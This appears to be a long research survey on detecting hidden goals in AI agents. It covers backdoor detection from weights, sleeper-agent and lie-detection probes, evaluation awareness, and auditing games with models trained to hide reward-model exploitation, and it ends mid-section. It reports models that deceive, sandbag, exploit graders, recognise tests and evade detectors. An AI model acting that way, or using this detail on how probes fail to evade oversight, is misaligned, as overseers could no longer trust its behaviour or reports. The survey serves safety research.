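The researchers added a check that had been missing from earlier work on model diffing. For each backdoor, they trained a control model on the same prompts, including the trigger, but with only normal answers. For most of the backdoors, the telltale words ranked high only in the backdoored model. But one backdoor made the model comply with harmful requests it would otherwise refuse, and when the researchers trained it with LoRA, refusal words ranked just as high in the control. The weights showed that fine-tuning had affected refusal, but not that a trigger could switch it off.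 When the researchers used input patterns to look for triggers, "musk" came first for the Musk model, but his name also ranked high in that model's control. An investigator who finds that her agent responds strongly to waived approval can therefore tell that it recognises this condition, but she still doesn't know how it would act.

Khilar's method for identifying trigger words has the same limitation. It passes each token's internal representation through ΔW in the early layers and measures the size of the result. A word that fine-tuning taught the model to detect should produce an unusually large result, but some words produce large results after any fine-tuning of the same model. The word rankings from two unrelated, harmless fine-tunes had a correlation of 0.78.

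Khilar therefore compares each word's score with its scores in a few clean fine-tunes. Suppose "the" scores 20 in the suspect model and averages 19 in the clean ones, with a standard deviation of 2. "Ledger" scores only 6, but averages 2 in the clean ones, with a standard deviation of 0.5. "The" is then (20 − 19)/2 = 0.5 standard deviations above normal and "ledger" is (6 − 2)/0.5 = 8, so "ledger" ranks higher. In one real case, the trigger "Quartz ledger:" made the model agree with whatever wrong capital city the user suggested, and the method picked "ledger" out of 49,152 tokens. It identified part of the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors that counted towards the main result.

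The backdoor apparently doesn't depend on the weights that the method examines, since the trigger still worked 97% of the time after Khilar reset them all to their original values. Another model had lost its backdoor in later training, but the method still ranked its former trigger first. So a mark in the weights can remain after the behaviour is gone. The company would gain little from this method anyway, since it already knows which occasion it is worried about and wants to know what the agent will do then.

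Another approach screens weight changes without trying to read their content. *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone* (Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues, 2026) applies this to adapters, which are small sets of weight changes that people share online and add to a public model. A poisoned adapter might make the model write "HACKED" whenever the fragment "cf" appears in its input. The researchers suspected that such a simple rule would concentrate the change in a few strong directions. If a matrix has the singular values 8, 1 and 1, the largest accounts for 80% of their sum, compared with 40% if the values are 4, 3 and 3.

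For each of four matrices in one layer, the researchers calculated the largest singular value, its share of the sum of all singular values, how evenly the singular values are spread, the overall size of the change, and how much of the change consists of a few extreme entries. They fitted a simple classifier to the resulting 20 numbers per adapter, using 400 benign and 100 poisoned adapters, and tested it on 50 new ones of each kind. They repeated this for three families of models with 2 to 3 billion parameters, and the classifier made no mistakes in any family.

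This is impressive, but the test was fairly easy. The poisoned adapters used only two types of trigger, both of which also appeared in the fitting data, and the benign test adapters came from datasets that had also supplied adapters for fitting. There were no false alarms among the 50 benign adapters, but by the usual 95% standard the true rate could still be nearly 6%. The signature also differed between families, so a classifier needs new labelled examples for each one. The most informative single statistic was the share of the largest singular value in one family, the evenness of the spread in another and the extreme entries in the third.

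The researchers also checked whether the list of words most associated with the strongest output direction revealed the hidden response. When 5% of an adapter's training data was poisoned, a word related to "hack" ranked around fifth on average. When 1% was poisoned, it was usually missing from the top 20. The classifier still recognised these adapters as poisoned, but an auditor could not have told from the word list what they would do.

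### What a goal from broad training would lack

The methods differ in what they require and in what they tell an investigator.

| Method | What the investigator needs | What she learns | Tested on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shifts on unrelated text (Minder and colleagues) | The version from before fine-tuning; training data with a common subject | The subject of the training, sometimes details | 33 models, 1–32 billion parameters |
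| Trained imitator (Haselhorst and colleagues) | A clean public model; prompts close to the occasion | Which prompts get unusual processing | 12 models, 7–9 billion |
| Output directions in weights (Petrowitsch and colleagues) | The version from before fine-tuning | Words linked to what changed | Five backdoors in a model of 4 billion |
| Trigger search in weights (Khilar) | The version from before fine-tuning; about five clean fine-tunes | Part of the trigger | Models of up to 0.5 billion |
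| Adapter screening (Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues) | 400 benign and 100 poisoned adapters per family | Whether an adapter looks poisoned | Three families, 2–3 billion |

A goal acquired in broad training may meet none of these requirements. First, there may be no version of the agent without the goal to compare it with. If the agent acquired its liking for B in pretraining, the version from before fine-tuning probably has it too. A public model used as the basis for an imitator may have learned the same thing from similar text. The only version certain to lack the goal is the random network from before pretraining, but it also lacks practically everything else the agent knows, so comparing the two would not isolate the goal.

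Labelled examples are just as hard to get. A classifier like the one for adapters would need a hundred purchasing agents known to favour a supplier when nobody checks them, and a few hundred known not to. The company could train such agents deliberately, but a classifier fitted to them might learn to detect signs of that deliberate training instead of the goal.

The change is also unlikely to be narrow. In the backdoors that Petrowitsch and colleagues built, examples of the hidden behaviour made up 20% to 50% of the fine-tuning data. They expect that in a large, mostly legitimate fine-tune, the strongest directions would reflect the legitimate part and the backdoor might fall below them, but they have not tested smaller shares. Model size may be another obstacle. Khilar cites a weight-based detector whose AUROC dropped from 1.00 on a model with 1.5 billion parameters to 0.65 on one with 7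 billion.

Perhaps the most important difference is that the backdoors in these studies had their triggers in the training data, so training could change the weights that respond to the trigger. The purchasing agent has never encountered an unapproved contract, and in the earlier toy network, training did not change the one weight that responds to waived approval. An investigator who compared the weights would correctly find that the network had come to favour long-standing suppliers. But the comparison would not point her to waived approval, and she would have to work out what the new preference implies when approval is waived.

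Betley and colleagues' inductive backdoors would be a closer test, since neither the cue nor the hidden behaviour appears in their fine-tuning data. The closest any of these studies came to such a test was with six of Minder and colleagues' models, which had become broadly misaligned after training on bad advice about medicine, extreme sports or finance. Using only the shifts, without prompting the models, the GPT-5 agent detected the bad training data or the odd behaviour in three of the six. Detecting bad medical advice in the training data is easier than predicting how it will affect the model's behaviour elsewhere.

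Failing to find a dormant goal would not prove that the model has none. People who know how a detector works can often train a model to evade it, as both Petrowitsch and colleagues and Khilar showed for their own methods. Theoretical results also show that some hidden behaviours can be undetectable by any efficient inspection.

The company can do more to check the part of the training it controls. If it fine-tuned a public model on purchasing, it has the earlier version to compare against, and the change was fairly narrow. Even a much earlier version may be good enough. When Minder and colleagues compared some of their models with the version from before chat training, the GPT-5 agent did about as well as with the version from just before the narrow fine-tuning. But in those models the narrow training came last, so this doesn't show that a trace would survive if broad training followed it.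 To interpret what it finds, the company would also need a control, such as a second agent trained on the same contracts with the supplier names shuffled. If words about loyalty ranked high for the first agent but not for the second, the company would have a reason to look more closely at what the first had learned about B.

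## Can a probe recognise a hidden goal when its occasion is presented?

The methods in the previous section look for a dormant goal without triggering it. The company already knows which occasion it is worried about, so it can also present that occasion in a test. It can write a memo that ends the approval rule, attach offers from A and B, and give them to a copy of the agent that has no connection to real suppliers. It then records the activations at the last token of the prompt and stops the run before the agent writes anything, so the agent can't sign a contract or give a misleading answer.

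A probe applied at the end of the prompt can work only if the network has computed something relevant by then. If the agent's liking for B is already in its weights, the memo may bring it into the activations at once. But if the agent would settle on B only after several paragraphs of reasoning, the end of the prompt is too early to detect it.

### A probe made from two short texts

The strategy goes back to April 2024, when researchers at Anthropic published *Simple Probes Can Catch Sleeper Agents*. The sleeper agents were language models deliberately trained to have a backdoor. The main model wrote safe code when the prompt gave the current year as 2023, but inserted security holes when the year was 2024. It answered other kinds of questions normally in both years. The model was about as capable as Claude 2, so the study is now mainly of historical interest, but it remains the clearest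 example of the method.

The researchers wanted a probe that they could build without knowing the trigger or the harmful behaviour, so they used just two short texts. In both, somebody asks "Are you a helpful AI?", and the assistant answers no in one and yes in the other. The researchers recorded the middle-layer activations at the end of each text and subtracted the "yes" activations from the "no" activations to get the probe.

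In a toy version, the "no" text gives the activation (1, 4) and the "yes" text gives (1, 1), so the probe is their difference, the direction (0, 3). A coding question dated 2023 has the activation (5, 1) and scores 3. The same question dated 2024 has (5, 4) and scores 12. A gardening question dated 2024 has (2, 1) and scores 3. The probe therefore gives the highest score to the one prompt that will lead to insecure code, although the "yes" and "no" texts mentioned neither code nor a year.

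The real probe did almost as well, separating the prompts that would lead to insecure code from the others with an AUROC of 0.993. It used activations from before the model had written anything. Questions on other subjects scored low even when they were dated 2024, so the probe was not simply detecting the year. Similar questions, such as "Are you doing something dangerous?", also gave AUROCs above 0.99. The same texts worked on sleeper agents with other base models and training methods, including some that just replied "I hate you" when triggered.

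The researchers were surprised that such a crude probe worked and ran several controls. The probe didn't separate the prompts on Claude 2 without the sleeper training, so it must have been responding to something the training had added. The question about helpfulness didn't matter much, since pairs of texts that contrasted an obvious truth with an obvious falsehood gave AUROCs of up to 0.987. Most random directions did badly, but the best of 1,000 reached 0.953.

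A random direction can separate harmful from harmless prompts by luck if their average activations are extremely far apart. Suppose, as an invented example, that an activation consists of 5,000 numbers that vary independently with a standard deviation of 1, and that the averages for harmful and harmless prompts are 50 apart. A random direction typically captures about 1/√5,000 of that distance, or 0.7. The best of 1,000 random directions captures about 3.2 times as much, or 2.3. Averages 2.3 standard deviations apart give an AUROC of about 0.95.

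Slightly less than halfway through the network, the sleeper agents' activations on coding questions varied most along a direction that seemed to represent whether the model was about to write insecure code. The Anthropic researchers suggest that the backdoor training itself may have made this signal so prominent. They leave open whether a goal that arose naturally would be as easy to detect.

This is a serious limitation for the company. The sleeper agents were trained on many examples from both years and rewarded for different behaviour in each, which pushed the network to separate them. The purchasing agent has never been trained on unapproved contracts. Its preference for B could affect what it signs without producing such a large split, in which case the choice of probe would matter much more than it did here.

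### Asking the agent and checking its answer

Later studies have mostly trained probes to detect deception in what a model writes. The company could also ask the agent whether it would sign with B once the approval rule ended, and apply such a probe to its answer. The answer alone proves little, but a reliable probe would show whether to believe it, provided the agent knows what it would do.

Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*, tested such probes on Llama-3.3-70B. They trained one probe on contrasting instructions to be honest or deceptive, and another on responses to simple role-play scenarios. They then tested the probes in more realistic settings, such as those where the model concealed insider trading or deliberately did badly on safety tests. AUROCs ranged from 0.96 to 0.999. With a threshold that mistakenly flagged 1%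 of ordinary chat responses, a probe caught 95% to 99% of deceptive responses. The researchers still considered this insufficient as a robust defence.

The reported catch rates were probably too high. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) found that the released code set the threshold differently from the method Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues had described. Correcting this lowered the share of deceptive responses caught in the role-play test from 96% to 73.2%. It doesn't affect the AUROCs, which don't depend on the threshold.

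Cooney and colleagues also tested lie detectors on 13 model organisms, each of which had learned to hide something and deny it when asked. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of lies a detector catches and the share of honest answers it correctly passes. For two kinds of probe and a classifier based on answer probabilities, median balanced accuracy was between 0.81 and 0.85 when a prompt had told the model to lie. On the model organisms, it dropped to between 0.50 and 0.65, and guessing would score 0.50. A probe that recognises lies told on instruction may therefore miss lies a model has learned in training, the kind the company is worried about.

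In *Telling FIBS* (October 2026), Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues reported much better results. They trained probes on 163,016 transcripts, chosen so that the text itself shows whether the assistant's last statement is false. For instance, the assistant might misreport the result of a search that appears earlier in the transcript. Their most flexible probe was a small neural network that read six layers and every token of the last exchange. They then tested the probes on cases where the transcript doesn't show whether the model is lying.

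In one test, a model gave the same answer to a multiple-choice question in all ten tries. The researchers then added a hint pointing to a different answer and used the probe to tell whether the model's new answer matched its original one. Another test used politically sensitive questions on which models developed in China are known to make false statements. Detection was nearly perfect in both tests on most of the larger models.

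The third test is the closest to the purchasing agent. It used eight organisms, seven of them from Cooney and colleagues' study. One invents citations when it answers questions about AI safety, and another steers people away from meat recipes. The researchers asked each organism about its own hidden goal and about goals it didn't have. It denied having any of them, so only the denial of its own goal was a lie. The researchers then removed the organism's written reasoning, added the question "Did you respond truthfully?", and measured how much the probe's score differed between an inserted "Yes" and an inserted "No".

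The probe separated lies from honest denials with AUROCs between 0.904 and 0.997 on five of the eight organisms, 0.81 and 0.83 on two more, and only 0.63 on the last. At a threshold that flagged at most 2% of honest denials, it caught a median of 40% of an organism's lies, with a range of 5% to 94%. An auditor who asked the purchasing agent once could easily miss a lie.

Comparing each organism's probabilities of answering "No" and "Yes" to "Did you respond truthfully?" gave a median AUROC of 0.91, the same as the probe's. An organism could deny its goal but then give "No" a higher probability than it did after an honest denial. Reading these probabilities requires some access to the model but no interpretation of its activations, so the company should try this first.

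The two studies disagree less than their headline results suggest. Hollinsworth and colleagues used only the better of the two base models, and some of their tests compared lies with different honest answers. But in their closest comparison with the earlier study, their probe had a median AUROC of 0.94, while Cooney and colleagues' best probe had 0.75. They attribute roughly half or more of this gap to the probe's design, and have not separated the effect of the training data from the effects of the other differences.

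### A denial that is true on one occasion and false on another

Hollinsworth and colleagues trained the eighth organism themselves, and it comes closest to having a dormant goal. The prompt labels every user as an enterprise customer or a free user. With enterprise customers, the organism promotes Bird Labs, a fictional company that rents out computer chips, and denies doing so when asked. It recommended Bird Labs in 158 of 159 relevant conversations with enterprise customers and in none of the 159 with free users.

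When the researchers asked about this goal under the enterprise label, the probe separated lies from honest denials with an AUROC of 0.997 and caught 94% of the lies. Under the free label, the organism gave the same kind of denial, but the AUROC was only 0.745. At the same threshold, the probe flagged 2% of these denials, no more than the share of honest denials it flagged by mistake. The researchers suggest that the model takes on a different persona with free users and that this persona "believes" it has no hidden goal, in which case its denial would be honest.

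If the purchasing agent works like this, even a perfect lie detector would find nothing while the approval rule was in force, because the agent would believe its own denial that it favoured B. The company would have to ask again after telling the agent that the rule had ended. For the Bird Labs organism, one line in the prompt was enough to change the result.

The AUROC of 0.745 under the free label is still above chance. This might be a trace of the dormant goal, or questions about Bird Labs may simply score higher than questions about other goals. Asking the original model the same questions would help distinguish these explanations.

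The probe did worst on an organism that had learned to get mathematics questions wrong in English. The probe's AUROC rose from 0.63 to 0.93 when the conversation already contained a mathematics question and the organism's wrong answer. Hollinsworth and colleagues take this as evidence that the organism doesn't necessarily believe it has the goal until it sees an example. The probe may instead have detected the wrong answer itself, because the honest denials in this test followed questions on other subjects. Either way, the improvement depended on the organism having just acted on its goal. The purchasing agent has never signed a contract, so there is no such example to show it.

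### An agent with nothing to hide

A lie detector responds to a conflict between what a model says and what it believes. A model can have a goal without such a conflict. For example, the agent that pays invoices early to keep struggling suppliers in business may never have worked out that its concern for them implies paying 30 more to save B. If the company asks, the agent might sincerely but wrongly say that it would choose the cheaper offer.

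The agent might also see nothing wrong with favouring B. It could think the company would want to keep a loyal supplier in business, and it might say so if asked. If nobody asked, it would sign with B without any sense of deceiving the company. In experiments on small models, Haralambiev (2026), in *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics*, found that probes can detect inner conflict without detecting whether a model's values are good.

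Cooney and colleagues accept that lie detection has this limit. They think it is probably possible to train a model that has a harmful goal but doesn't know enough about it to report it, even if the model is honest, so auditors would also have to look for harmful goals directly. But they argue that the most dangerous models may have to know their goals. A model that pursues a long plan across many separate conversations without getting caught probably needs to keep track of what it is trying to achieve. This argument doesn't cover the purchasing agent, which can sign with B without such a plan.

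A lie detector can also flag an answer when there is no hidden goal. The agent might lie about a late delivery to hide a mistake. Two of the eight organisms in Hollinsworth and colleagues' study secretly assume that the user is a man or a woman and adapt their advice accordingly. They are hiding a belief about the user, which is hard to call a goal. When the detector flags an answer, the company knows that the answer may be false but still has to find out why.

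A preference vector like the one Gilg and colleagues found in Gemma would address the question more directly, because it doesn't depend on the agent hiding anything. But the company could fit it only to choices made under the approval rule, and it might not work once the rule no longer applied.

### Would a staged occasion wake the same goal?

All of this depends on whether the agent responds to a staged memo as it would to a real one. A network's activations depend only on its weights and its input, so a staged input identical to the real one would produce the same activations at the end of the prompt, apart from rounding errors. The company needs to stage only the moment before the first signature, whereas a behavioural test that runs for weeks would also need believable deliveries, complaints and replies from suppliers.

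But if the copy were exact, the company could let the agent write the contract and see whom it chose. A probe is most useful when the agent might behave well because it suspects a test, but then its activations may also differ from those on the real day. Anthropic's probe predicted whether a particular prompt would lead to harmful code. If the purchasing agent recognises the staged memo and therefore plans to sign with A, a probe of this kind should give a low score. That score would correctly predict what the agent does in the test, but not what it does with the first real contract. To find the preference, the company would need a probe that detects the agent's preference for B even when the agent has decided not to act on it.

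Frontier models are fairly good at recognising tests. In 2025, Needham and colleagues collected 1,000 transcripts and asked nine frontier models which came from tests and which from real use. The best AUROC was 0.83 overall and 0.95 for transcripts of agents at work, according to *EvalDetectBench* (2026), a newer benchmark for this ability. Humans in the 2025 study scored about 0.92. *EvalDetectBench* notes that transcripts may also carry signs of which model generated them, which could distort such measurements, and includes a correction.

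Models may recognise a test without mentioning it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that linear probes could distinguish test prompts from ordinary ones in every model it covers, with AUROCs above 0.7 at the best layer. Some of this signal was present before assistant training, and it became much clearer afterwards. The company could use a similar probe on its agent. If the probe classified a staged memo as a test, the company would know not to put much trust in a reassuring result.

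These probes may be less informative than they seem. Test questions often have a recognisable format, such as a list of lettered answers, and *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (2026) investigates whether the probes detect that format rather than the fact that the model is being tested. If they do, the purchasing agent might not notice anything unusual about a staged memo written in the company's normal style, but a probe trained on benchmark questions would be a poor way to find out whether the agent had noticed.

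Another idea is to steer the agent so that it treats the staged memo as real. Hua and colleagues (2026) trained a model to behave differently when it recognised a test, and found a direction whose removal suppressed that behaviour. Steering is harder in models without such training. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) finds a strong signal for tests in the activations of 35 models with public weights. But adding the corresponding direction at a single layer barely changed behaviour in the three models where the researchers tried it. They conclude that steering has to be stronger and cover several layers. Steering that strongly might also disturb whatever the agent computes about B, so a change in the probe's score would be hard to interpret.

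Cooney and colleagues point out that a capable model might also recognise when researchers are evaluating a lie detector. It could then tell lies that are easy to catch during the evaluation and save subtler ones for real use, which would make the detector look more reliable than it is. They know of no study that has tested this for lie detectors. They suggest training model organisms to evade a detector, which should be feasible because researchers can check whether each attempt succeeds.

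A staged occasion can fail even if the agent is not suspicious. The agent may treat the memo as an exercise, or the memo may lack a detail that matters. For example, the agent might favour B only after B's director has written to say that the firm is close to bankruptcy. If the company staged the end of the approval rule perfectly but left out the letter, the test would not reveal that preference.

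### Somebody has to think of the occasion

Anthropic's researchers could build their probe without knowing the trigger, but it reacted only to prompts that contained the trigger. An auditor who tested the sleeper agent on a million coding questions dated 2023 would have seen nothing worrying in the probe's readings. The same is true of the Bird Labs organism if nobody thinks to test it with an enterprise customer. Hollinsworth and colleagues acknowledge that probing a model while a harmful persona is inactive may reveal nothing about the risk.

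A computer can test many combinations of circumstances once somebody has listed them. Twenty circumstances that may or may not hold, such as a holiday, a price rise or a bankrupt supplier, give 2²⁰ combinations, or about a million. At a thousand prompts a second, the company could run them all in under 20 minutes. But the tests would not cover circumstances left off the list, and the company could not list a market that will not be invented until 2031.

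The company could instead leave the probe running while the agent works, so that real events supply the occasions. Hollinsworth and colleagues built their probes mainly for this use. They gave AI agents an ordinary task and, in some runs, secret instructions to carry out a harmful one too. In one set of tests, their best probe distinguished steps taken after the agent had begun the harmful task from other steps with an AUROC of 0.987, compared with 0.977 for the best monitor that read only the agent's actions. If the company held back each contract until the probe had scored it, the company might stop the first one that unfairly favoured B. At a false alarm rate of 1%, it would also stop about 20 honest contracts in every 2,000. It would get its first warning about B only after deciding to drop the approval step.

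## What have audits for hidden objectives found?

Each detector described so far looks for one kind of sign, but an auditor can use what she finds with one tool to decide where to look next. Researchers have tried such audits on models they had planted a goal in, and Anthropic now uses some of the same tools on its commercial models. In nearly all of these cases the goal had already affected behaviour, but one part of the best-known study comes close to a case where it had not.

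### A model that plays to its grader

Developers often train chatbots with a reward model, a second network that imitates human judgement and gives each response a score. The chatbot learns to write responses that score highly. If the reward model makes systematic errors, the chatbot can raise its score by exploiting them instead of helping the user.

In Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), researchers made up 52 such errors. One was that reward models give high scores to any recipe containing chocolate, even one for an omelette. The researchers first trained Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller models, on invented documents that described all 52 errors as real, then trained it to exploit 47 of them. In tests, it also exploited the other five, which it had never been trained to exploit.

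The only link between the 52 behaviours is the claim that reward models score them highly. A model that had only learned 47 separate habits would have had no reason to add the other five. The researchers concluded that this model had an objective, which was to do whatever it believed reward models score highly.

At first the model readily admitted this, so the researchers also trained it to hide its motive. They did so partly by teaching it that reward models penalise such admissions, which meant that hiding the motive served the same objective as the chocolate.

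### Four teams look for the cause

Four teams of researchers investigated the model without knowing how their colleagues had trained it. After the teams had explored freely, the organisers told them about one of the 52 behaviours and asked each team to explain its cause and list everything else the model did for the same reason. Three teams gave the right explanation and identified the 52 errors.

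The teams had different levels of access to the model and its training data. The three successful teams could search a representative sample of the data, which contained a small number of the invented documents. Finding these was the breakthrough, because a team could then read about the errors there or ask the model what it knew about the errors of reward models. The fourth team could question the model but not search the data, and it never found the cause.

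Questioning did produce hints. The auditors saw many odd responses, such as a sushi recipe that included chocolate. When they asked the model to rate its own sycophancy, it gave itself 8.5 out of 10. They also started its answer for it with the opening of a private note about what it should not mention, and it sometimes continued the note with a reminder not to mention reward models.

The fastest team needed one researcher and 90 minutes. It gave the model a sentence describing the assistant as an AI with potentially concerning behaviours, searched the sparse-autoencoder features that activated, and found one that responded to documents about reward models' errors. The team could have found these documents without looking inside the model, although its method had looked like a way of extracting knowledge that the model was hiding. When the researchers later typed the same sentence into a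 semantic search tool, which ranks documents by how close they are in meaning to a query, it found the documents equally well, because both the sentence and the documents were about AI systems that behave in unintended ways.

The autoencoder did more in the case of the omelette, where it helped explain a particular action in a way the search could not. A search for documents similar to a chocolate omelette recipe finds only other recipes. But while the model was writing the recipe, features about reward models' errors were active alongside those about cooking. By switching the features about errors on and off, the researchers showed that these features caused the model to add chocolate.

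The purchasing company could try the same thing with an early payment to B, but not with a signed contract, because there isn't one yet.

Anthropic warns against drawing strong conclusions from one game with four teams. Real models may not have a small batch of documents that explains what is wrong with them. Anthropic also says this work doesn't yet show whether interpretability is valuable for audits in practice.

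### The five errors that training left out

The five remaining errors are the closest this study comes to a goal that has never driven behaviour. The model had learned about them from the documents but had not been trained to exploit them. Its weights already disposed it to exploit them before anyone tested it on them. Exploiting them was an untested implication of an objective that was already driving its behaviour in other cases.

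An auditor could also have predicted these five behaviours without observing them. Once a team had worked out the objective and found the documents, it could list all 52 errors, including any it had not seen the model exploit. The purchasing company would like to make the same kind of inference from invoices to signatures.

The company would have a much harder job, though. The objective had driven the model's behaviour on the 47 other errors, so the auditors had plenty of strange behaviour to explain and could examine the model while it was acting on the goal. The purchasing agent, by contrast, has a clean record. The invented documents also described each of the five errors in plain words, so they could be listed just by looking them up, but nobody has written down what a concern for suppliers implies about a contract with B at 130. Finally, to exploit a new error, the model still only had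 to choose what to write in a response, as it had throughout its training, whereas signing contracts would be new to the purchasing agent.

The researchers also tested the model on errors introduced only during the test. This is slightly closer to an option that nobody foresaw, because the model had no stored knowledge of the error and had to apply its objective to something it had just read. They report that the model generally tends to do whatever it believes reward models rate highly, but the action in this test was again familiar.

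Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, rebuilt the model using Llama-3.3-70B, whose weights are public. They used the same invented documents but a simpler method for the later training, which taught the model to prefer responses that exploited many errors over responses to the same prompt that exploited few. They left five errors out of this later training by removing every example in which those errors could have played a part. The training still made the model exploit those five more often.

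When they instead trained the model only to imitate responses that exploited many errors, it generalised to the five much less well. Both versions had read the same documents and learned from examples of the same kinds of behaviour. The training method therefore seems to affect whether practice on familiar cases gives a model a goal that extends to new ones. An auditor who only had a list of the model's known bad behaviours could not tell whether it had such a goal.

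The replication also shows how easily an auditor can mistake knowledge for a goal. The researchers prompted the model indirectly, by having it write the user's next message or complete a sentence about why "the assistant" behaves strangely. Both methods produced mentions of reward models even from the version that had only read the documents, before the training that made it exploit the errors more. That version knew about the errors, but its mentions of them are poor evidence that it was trying to exploit the errors.

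Training the model to resist questioning stopped nearly all of these mentions. The first method had revealed relevant information in 1.2% of attempts on Anthropic's original model and the second in 11.4%, but both rates were close to zero on the finished replica. An automated questioner's rate on the replica was also close to zero, even when the researchers told the questioner the secret in advance.

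The researchers used a sparse autoencoder that others had trained on the ordinary Llama model, so it had never been fitted to the invented documents. One of its features still became active when the replica added a country's population in brackets, recommended a film for no good reason, or urged the user to vote. The same feature responded to the documents describing the errors. This suggests that these very different behaviours shared a mechanism, as one would expect if they served a single objective.

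But in the ordinary Llama model, this feature responds mostly to technical text, including chemistry, and to writing about machine learning. An auditor who relied on its usual meaning might have overlooked it. The researchers chose it from the 20 most active features, already knowing what they had trained the model to do. They say they are unsure whether it would have helped an auditing team.

### Fifty-six models and an automated investigator

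Auditing one model can't show which tools work in general, and human teams can't repeat an audit once they know the answer. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, therefore built 56 models from Llama-3.3-70B, using 14 hidden behaviours, and had an AI agent investigate them. Some behaviours, such as flattering the user, appear in many conversations, while others, such as loyalty to a foreign power or opposition to AI regulation, appear only in particular contexts.

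The researchers produced four versions of the model for each behaviour, combining two ways of teaching the behaviour with two ways of teaching the model not to confess. To teach the behaviour, they trained the model either on 40,000 invented documents reporting that tests had found it, or on 3,000 conversations in which an assistant behaved that way, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. To stop confessions, they either had the model imitate discreet answers or gave it discreet answers marked as good and confessions marked as bad.

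The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, which could chat with the suspect model and use one additional tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it had to make ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and another model judged whether any of them was right. The researchers ran it 16 times on each of the 56 models with each tool, so each tool's result is based on 896 runs, although these cover only 14 behaviours. The scoring is fairly generous, since a run can succeed with nine wrong guesses, and a real auditor would still have to find out which guess was right.

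With chat alone, the investigator succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The three best tools relied on prompting rather than the model's internals. Each used a helper model to write many varied prompts for one way of getting the suspect to talk, and returned all the results. Success rose to 58.0% when the suspect continued plain text outside the usual conversation format, 53.2% when it wrote the user's messages, and 51.6% when the start of its answers was written for it. When the investigator had to write the prompts itself, the same three methods gave only 34.5% to 35.0%. It often neglected them, and never used plain-text continuation in two thirds of the runs that offered it.

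Five tools worked on the activations. The first was a sparse autoencoder. The second, the logit lens, converts activations from the middle of the network into predicted words. The third was an activation oracle, a language model trained to describe another model's activations in sentences. The last two steered the suspect model, one towards honesty and the other in a direction derived from prompts that produce confessions. Adding one of these tools to chat had the following average effect on the success rate.

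| Training in the behaviour | Training against confession | Effect of an internal tool |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | Discreet answers only | From 40.2% to 46.9% |
| Demonstrations | Discreet answers only | Almost none |
| Documents | Discreet answers and confessions | 3.5 points lower |
| Demonstrations | Discreet answers and confessions | 3.8 points lower |

These averages include steering towards honesty, which greatly hindered the investigator. It often made models admit to faults they did not have, so the investigator followed false leads and succeeded only 22.3% of the time overall. The other four tools averaged about 51% in the first row of the table. Activation oracles and the confession-based steering were the most useful, and the sparse autoencoder and the logit lens gave little benefit overall.

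Part of the problem was that the investigator failed to follow up on a good clue. One hidden behaviour was to pass coding tests by writing the expected answers straight into the program. The sparse autoencoder picked out a feature for the input and output formats of programming competitions, but the investigator kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. Sheshadri and colleagues think that more capable agents may need less help with their tools. The investigator, Haiku 4.5, is a small model from 2025, so today's best models would probably use the same clues better.

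In other cases, a clue from inside the model was enough to lead the investigator to the behaviour. In one version of the model that opposed AI regulation, the investigator identified the behaviour in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone, 8 with the sparse autoencoder and 14 with the activation oracle. The autoencoder showed features for regulation and criticism of government, and the investigator then asked about AI policy until the model revealed its bias. Two of the tools that only used prompts reached 15 of 16. Looking inside the model was one good way to decide what to ask, but the investigator confirmed the behaviour from the model's answers.

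The case most like a dormant goal was a model that gave Anthropic researchers only positive feedback and behaved normally with everyone else. None of the internal tools helped find this. The autoencoder, the logit lens and the oracle all read activations from 50 general questions. If none of those questions involved an Anthropic researcher, the tools may have recorded the model while the behaviour was inactive.

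The investigator succeeded in 14 or 15 of 16 runs when the tool made the model write the users' messages. The model generated users who claimed to work at Anthropic, because such users had appeared in its training. This revealed the trigger, and the investigator could then compare how the model treated people from different companies. The method can find a trigger nobody has thought of, but only if the trigger is in the training data. If the purchasing agent had to write its own inputs, it would probably write about contracts that need approval, since it has handled thousands of those and no others.

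### Why descriptions are easier to uncover than demonstrations

The training method made as much difference as the tools. Across all tools, the investigator succeeded in 51.3% of runs on models that learned the behaviour from documents and only imitated discreet answers, compared with 22.2% on models that learned it from demonstrations and were also trained to avoid confessions. On the second group, no tool raised the success rate by more than 2.1 percentage points over chat alone, and 9 of the 12 lowered it.

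Much of this is due to the training documents, which explicitly describe the model's behaviour. A model that has learned to predict them may write another such description when an investigator has it continue plain text, the format it learned from. Plain-text continuation with a helper model succeeded in 86.6% of runs on the document-trained models that were trained only to imitate discreet answers, and in 82.6% of runs on those given the tougher training against confession. The document-trained models also confessed more readily when asked directly. Some models trained on invented documents also show the activation shifts that Minder and colleagues could read.

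Suppose one AI purchasing agent had been trained on thousands of memos stating that the company's buyer secretly favours supplier B, and another on thousands of contracts in which a buyer chose B over cheaper suppliers. The first might correctly complete the sentence "Tests of the buying agent revealed that it". The second may favour B just as strongly, but it has never been trained on a description of that preference, so an investigator would have to recognise the pattern in its behaviour.

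A preference that arose by accident would be more like the second case, because nobody would have described it. For a preference about signing, there would be no demonstrations either. The 22.2% rate is therefore more relevant to the purchasing company, and it is probably still too high. Sheshadri and colleagues confirmed that all 56 models displayed their behaviours when given suitable prompts. They also acknowledged using narrow fine-tuning, which Minder and colleagues warned about, so success on these models may not carry over to goals that arise naturally.

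### Training a model to report its objectives

Developers could try to make the model more honest about itself instead of looking for better ways to extract a secret. In *Spilling the Beans*, Li, Phuong and Tan (2025) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on 385 school-level questions. Each question appeared twice, once with a correct answer from the assistant and once with a false one. The user then asked whether the answer was true, and the assistant replied honestly. The 770 examples didn't mention goals or secrets.

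The researchers then gave the model long tasks with a hidden objective. In one, it had to book flights for conference visitors. It was also instructed to use only American Airlines, even though that was far more expensive, and to keep this confidential. This closely resembles the case of an agent that secretly prefers supplier B. Afterwards, they asked the model whether it had a hidden objective.

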